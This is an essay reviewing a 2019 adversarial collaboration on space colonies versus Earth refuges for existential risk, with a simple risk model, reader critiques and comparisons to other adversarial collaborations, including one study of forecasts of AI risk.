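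*Space settlement and the time of perils* answers that not every colony has to be safe. Some groups would leave Earth for religious or moral reasons, or to escape existential risks, and would cut off contact. If there were enough colonies, humanity could have a long future even if only a few of these isolated groups survived. Chaostician, a reader of the 2019 essay, had also thought persecuted religious movements were the most natural founders of refuges, and mentioned the Puritans and the Mormons.

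One commenter on the forum post objected that living on another planet would probably always require technology at least as good as today's, and that colonies might depend on Earth for manufacturing. A hermit colony would have to make everything itself. It would also be the kind of neighbour Torres fears, because nobody else could check its values and intentions. The isolation that protects it from shared catastrophes might therefore make other worlds more afraid of it.

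### An illustrative model

A simple model with illustrative numbers shows how much these disagreements matter. Suppose that in each century, every world has a 10 percent chance of a local catastrophe that kills everyone on it, and there is a 2 percent chance of a shared catastrophe that kills everyone everywhere. If humanity lives on one planet, its risk of extinction is 11.8 percent per century (1 − 0.9 × 0.98). With three self-sufficient worlds, the chance of a local catastrophe on all three is one in a thousand, so the total risk falls to about 2.1 percent.

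Now suppose each pair of worlds also has a 1 percent chance per century of a war that destroys every world. For *n* worlds, with a local risk *l*, a shared risk *s* and a war risk *w* per pair, the risk of extinction is

1 − (1 − *s*)(1 − *l*ⁿ)(1 − *w*)^(*n*(*n* − 1)/2)

Three worlds make three pairs, and their risk rises to about 5.0 percent, still less than half that of one planet. With three worlds, colonization stops helping when the risk per pair reaches about 3.4 percent. With ten worlds, which make 45 pairs, it stops helping when the risk per pair reaches only about 0.23 percent.

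The table shows what happens under other assumptions. In every row, one planet alone has a risk of 11.8 percent.

| Assumption | Three worlds | Ten worlds |
|---|---|---|
| No war | 2.1% | 2.0% |
| 1% chance of war per pair, destroying every world | 5.0% | 37.7% |
| 1% chance of war per pair, destroying only the two that fight | 2.4% | 2.0% |
| One 1% chance of a general war that destroys every world | 3.1% | 3.0% |
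| 1% chance of war per pair, destroying every world, with local risk 2% and shared risk 10% | 12.7% | 42.7% |
| No war, but each world adds its own 2% chance of a shared catastrophe | 6.0% | 18.3% |

The alarming figure for ten worlds depends on two doubtful assumptions. The first, which Torres's argument requires, is that every war between two worlds also destroys the rest. If a war destroys only the two worlds that fight it, the others survive and most of the added danger disappears.

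The model also treats the 45 possible wars as independent. Real wars tend to cluster, since allies join in and the same political crisis can set off several conflicts. If each pair still has a 1 percent chance of war but the wars tend to happen together, the chance of at least one war among ten worlds could be from 1 percent to about 36 percent. Some pairs would also be more dangerous than others. Two colonies that never communicate probably have less reason to fight than Earth and a rebellious Mars.

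The row with a shared risk of 10 percent fits Thorstad's view better. The risk for one planet is unchanged, but colonies can now remove very little of it, and a 1 percent chance of total war per pair is enough to make three worlds more dangerous than one. In the last row, colonies add danger even without war. That row is based on another comment on the forum post, which argued that each additional civilization might invent something able to destroy all the others.

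Even if every war were total and independent, the safest number of worlds in the model would be two, assuming a 1 percent chance of war per pair. The risk would then be about 4.0 percent. A third world would remove less than one percentage point of local risk but add two possible wars. A single colony would reduce the risk of extinction unless the chance of a total war with Earth exceeded about 9 percent per century, or about 2 percent if most of the other risk is shared. Torres's argument is therefore much weaker against a first colony than against a dozen.

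## How readers judged the essay and what it shows about the method

Several readers of Nick D and Rob S's essay wanted a comparison of the catastrophes that each kind of refuge would survive. Readers missed this more than a discussion of war between worlds. The commenter eric23 thought the comparison should have been the core of the argument and reported learning nothing of value without it. inhibition-stabilized agreed, because the choice of catastrophes to guard against can drastically change what a refuge costs. sclmlw, the immunologist, thought the authors had paid too little attention to the risks themselves and that this had weakened their conclusion.

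hnau, who had also complained that the essay didn't estimate benefits, gave it 4 out of 10 and called it "neither gripping nor professional". By hnau's reading, the authors had put the cost of a refuge at $1 billion to $10 billion on Earth and $10 billion to $100 billion in space, while the benefits were uncertain by several factors of ten. A tenfold difference in cost then seemed too small to choose by, and hnau expected that if refuges ever became practical, people would build both kinds.

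This isn't quite right, because most of the uncertainty applies equally to both. If a colony and a refuge on Earth protected people from the same catastrophes, the cheaper one would be the better buy, however much the protection was worth. A colony would be worth ten times the cost only if it protected against much more. So the important complaint is hnau's other one, that the essay never worked out how much more a colony would protect against.

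Loriot was harsher, comparing the authors to two science fiction fans arguing about what colour to paint their warp drives. That seems unfair to an essay that spends so long on what went wrong in Biosphere 2. Mark V Anderson thought the Biosphere 2 discussion was the most valuable part because it showed that people need to run sealed habitats on Earth for several years before trying one in space.

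The warmest praise came from imoimo, who found the essay "vastly more readable" than the other entries published so far, never felt overloaded with data, and knew by the end where each author stood. The contest rules told partners to write as a united front, so this praise suggests that the authors helped their readers by not following that rule closely. imoimo also praised them for finding a crux and resolving it. JohnBuridan, who had co-written an entry the year before, replied that the conclusion was the one part that made no sense to him.

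### The vote and Alexander's verdict

The essay on calorie restriction won the readers' vote with 26.9 percent, just ahead of the essay on eating meat with 26.2 percent. Because the gap was so small, Scott Alexander split the prize money almost evenly, giving the winners $1,300 and the runners-up $1,200. His own vote was worth ten percentage points, enough to decide the result, but he didn't say how he had used it.

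In *2019 Adversarial Collaboration Winners*, Alexander reported that every entry got at least 25 votes. He gave no figure for the space essay but said the circumcision essay did better than average. The average for eight entries is 12.5 percent of the vote, so the other five, including the space essay, must have received less than 35 percent between them, or under 7 percent each on average.

The essay on space may have lost some votes because it was published later. Erusian, who had co-written the entry on automation, noticed that the three essays Alexander published first had taken most of the votes. Grantford suspected that readers remember best what they read first, and pointed out that the first essay published in 2018 had won too. whereamigoing thought instead that the more conscientious teams might have finished earlier.

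Alexander himself thought the authors had presented a lot of evidence for one side, then switched to the other based on one paragraph about something they had never mentioned before. If that was their crux, he wished they had analysed it in more depth.

Alexander then quoted three voters who liked the essay. One thought it presented both sides fairly and reached an insightful conclusion. Another said that no other entry had dealt so fully with its chosen question while still reaching a joint conclusion. The third liked the "non-obvious conclusion" and the pretty pictures. Alexander explained that he included favourable comments on all the entries because people find it easier to nitpick than to praise. Because he chose these comments for being favourable, they don't show how many voters liked the essay.

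Two of these voters praised the ending that Alexander criticized. It was not obvious, partly because nothing earlier in the essay had prepared readers for it.

In the discussion of the results, NoRandomWalk suggested judging these essays by how well they assure readers who don't know the subject that nobody is hiding an obvious counterargument. Experts can argue among themselves, so this assurance is the main use of an adversarial collaboration. The essay's last paragraph does badly by this standard, because Alexander and several commenters quickly thought of objections it doesn't mention.

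### How the pairing shaped the essay

The way entrants found their partners helps explain some of the essay's gaps. In July 2019 somebody proposed a collaboration on whether humanity should soon establish several self-sustaining colonies in space to reduce existential risk. Others asked what data such an essay could use. In the comments on Slate Star Codex's *Adversarial Collaboration Update*, the proposer expected to estimate the cost of a colony and the likelihood of the catastrophes it could protect against. The essay published in December included the costs, but instead of probabilities it had a chart of how worried the authors were.

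A commenter called thevoiceofthevoid offered to argue the other side of the July proposal. The commenter agreed that existential risk was vitally important and deserved funding, but thought that most catastrophes capable of killing everyone on Earth would also kill the people in nearby colonies. The commenter also thought a self-sufficient colony would be extremely hard to build and would probably bring no direct benefit, so the money would do more good if spent on preventing catastrophes.

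Both partners in the published collaboration believed in refuges. An advocate of colonies paired with thevoiceofthevoid would have had to name the catastrophes that a colony would survive and people on Earth would not, which eric23 and hnau found missing from the essay. The advocate would also have had to show that money was better spent on a colony than on prevention. The actual partners had little reason to raise these questions, because doubts about refuges in general would have weakened both proposals.

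That pair might never have finished, though. Too many people were waiting for a partner to take up their own idea, so Alexander experimented with letting only people whose usernames began with A to M propose new topics, while everyone else had to accept somebody else's. Of the seven teams that had registered by then, only two, on circumcision and on eating meat, appear under the same names among the eight that finished. TracingWoodgrains, half of the team that won the readers' vote in 2018, had signed up for two topics, and neither produced an entry. Frederic Mari offered to argue about automation with Erusian, who ended up writing the essay with Doug S.

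Froolow, who co-wrote the essay on eating meat, thought that half of a collaboration depends on the partner you get. An entrant who insisted on the most challenging opponent could easily have finished with no essay.

### What a concession proves

Some voters had a related doubt about the runner-up, whose conclusion was fairly favourable to vegetarianism. They wondered whether the evidence supported this or the partner on the other side just hadn't tried very hard. Alexander replied that the partner had posted a comment explaining what had convinced him. He was delighted to have found the one part of the world where people changed their minds too readily, but said that with unlimited money he would have paid famous intellectuals whom everybody trusted to defend their positions.

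Aapje was less impressed, and thought a big change of mind in a contest like this strongly suggests that the person's original position was weak, either poorly researched or not firmly held. caryatis thought the partners had basically been on the same side all along.

The essay on space gives some support to each of these explanations. The advocate of Earth thought of the abandonment argument, and so conceded to an argument the other side had not made. This looks like honesty, since someone who only wanted to win, or to finish the essay, is unlikely to have looked for a fatal objection to their own case.

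But the advocate of Earth also conceded the whole debate over a single argument that neither partner had researched, which suggests that the advocate didn't hold the position very firmly. Conceding was also a small change of position, since both partners agreed at the start and at the end that humanity should build refuges. So although the concession is good evidence that the advocate was open-minded, it is weak evidence that colonies are the better choice.

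The argument's origin also helps explain why the authors examined it so little. An adversarial collaboration relies on each partner to attack the other's arguments. The advocate of colonies had no reason to attack this one, because it helped their side, and the advocate of Earth, who would normally have criticized it, already believed it. The argument also came up only towards the end of their work.

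In the 2018 contest, participants had changed their views much less. Alexander wrote in Slate Star Codex's *Adversarial Collaboration Contest Results* that almost nobody had changed their mind on the overall question, but almost everyone had moderated their opinion at least a little. TracingWoodgrains, who thought schools served bright children badly, and Michael Pershan, a teacher, nearly always agreed about what a study showed, but they argued for about a hundred pages over how much it mattered. In the entry on transgender children, a_reader had opposed transition before adulthood and said this view hadn't shifted much. The two partners agreed to present the evidence without making recommendations.

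Even partners who signed a clear conclusion didn't always believe it. The 2018 essay on vaccination strongly rejected the idea that vaccines raise the risk of other diseases. Alexander was excited until he learned that Mark Davis, the partner who opposed vaccines, still wasn't convinced. Davis had only agreed that the burden of proof was on him and that he hadn't met it. Alexander worried that Mark Webb, the other partner, had in return gone easy on Davis's claim that countries don't need compulsory vaccination. He also suspected that the partners on an essay about Islam and democracy had reached agreement by drifting to an easier question.

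Each side gives something up in the last two paragraphs of the essay on space. This could be another trade, but people who are bargaining don't usually concede "without reservation".

### The end of the contest

Alexander didn't plan to hold another contest the next year. Of 30 teams, 22 had dropped out before the deadline, and he worried that a lot of their work had gone to waste. Converting everyone's documents for the blog had also taken him surprisingly long. And he felt two years had been enough to explore the format, so people with real questions could now adapt it to their own needs. He expected to run a book review contest instead.

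When Alexander published the list of entries on Slate Star Codex, he told a commenter that he had imagined adversarial collaborations as "an amazing new truthseeking tool" that would catch on once he got them started. He still thought they were pretty good, but nobody else was rushing to organize them. Another commenter, Randy M, pointed out that Alexander was asking people to write research papers in their spare time, and thought the practice would do more good if it spread among professional researchers.

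The pay was poor. TracingWoodgrains had advised future entrants to set aside 50 to 100 hours. At that rate, the two winners in 2019, who got $650 each, earned $6.50 to $13 an hour. The other six of the eight teams that finished earned nothing.

Froolow thought the format was worth another try, with the partners drafting the essay before they looked at the evidence. They would leave the results blank and write down which findings would change their minds, so they would have to identify their cruxes before they knew which side the research favoured. The advocate of Earth might have written, "I will concede if governments usually abandon expensive projects of this kind within fifty years." The pair could then have looked up how long governments had paid for similar projects. The Antarctic bases on their own list of precedents would have been a counterexample, because governments have kept some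 of them going for more than half a century.

But fixing a crux in advance helps only if the crux is well chosen. Webb and Davis had agreed beforehand on what would make Webb give up his support for compulsory vaccination. Webb conceded after finding that some countries achieve herd immunity without compulsion, while others fall short despite it. Alexander thought this was too simple, because those countries might have a different culture or health system, and what worked there might not work in the United States. Webb himself recommended that a moderator reject badly chosen conditions in future.

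### Collaborations that fix the test in advance

The Adversarial Collaboration Project at the University of Pennsylvania has kept the parts of Daniel Kahneman's method that Alexander left out. It supports scholars who disagree about politically charged questions in the social and behavioural sciences. As in Kahneman's protocol, the two sides agree on a test before they see any results. They must also describe each other's positions in terms the other side considers fair, and they publish the results jointly, whichever side the results support.

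Agreeing on a test beforehand would have helped Nick D and Rob S most. This requires both sides to decide what would count as evidence while they still disagree, so each has a reason to look for flaws in a test that might favour the other.

A much larger example is the Cogitate Consortium's test of two theories of consciousness, published in *Nature* in 2025. According to global neuronal workspace theory, people become conscious of something when the brain broadcasts it widely, with the prefrontal cortex playing a central part. Integrated information theory ties consciousness to how tightly a network is connected, and its supporters expect the relevant network to be mainly towards the back of the brain. Supporters of both theories agreed on predictions in advance, and the consortium then recorded brain activity in 256 people as they looked at images for varying lengths of time.

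Both theories got some predictions right and some important ones wrong. Integrated information theory predicted that areas at the back of the brain would stay synchronized for as long as a person saw the image, but the researchers didn't find this. Workspace theory predicted a fresh burst of activity when the image disappeared, but this was mostly absent. Neither camp gave up its theory. Judged by concessions, two amateurs writing for a blog did better than the whole consortium, but the consortium's readers learned which predictions had failed.

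The Forecasting Research Institute used adversarial collaboration to study existential risk from artificial intelligence in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024). It brought together 22 people who disagreed about the danger. The worried group, all experts in a relevant field, put the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20 percent. The sceptics, mostly people with excellent records in forecasting tournaments, put it at 0.12 percent. Neither group moved much towards the other during the study.

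The participants also searched for cruxes that events would settle by 2030 and estimated how much each answer would change their forecasts. One of the best would be expected to close only about 5 percent of the gap, or one percentage point out of roughly twenty. So even people who look hard for a crux may not find one that resolves much of their disagreement, and an argument that seems to resolve all of it at once probably deserves closer scrutiny.

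The groups' forecasts were much closer when the question covered the next thousand years and a wider range of harms, including a large fall in population or very low wellbeing. The sceptics put the chance that AI would have such severe effects on humanity at 30 percent, and the worried group put it at 40 percent. Much of their disagreement was about how soon AI might cause harm and how severe that harm might be.
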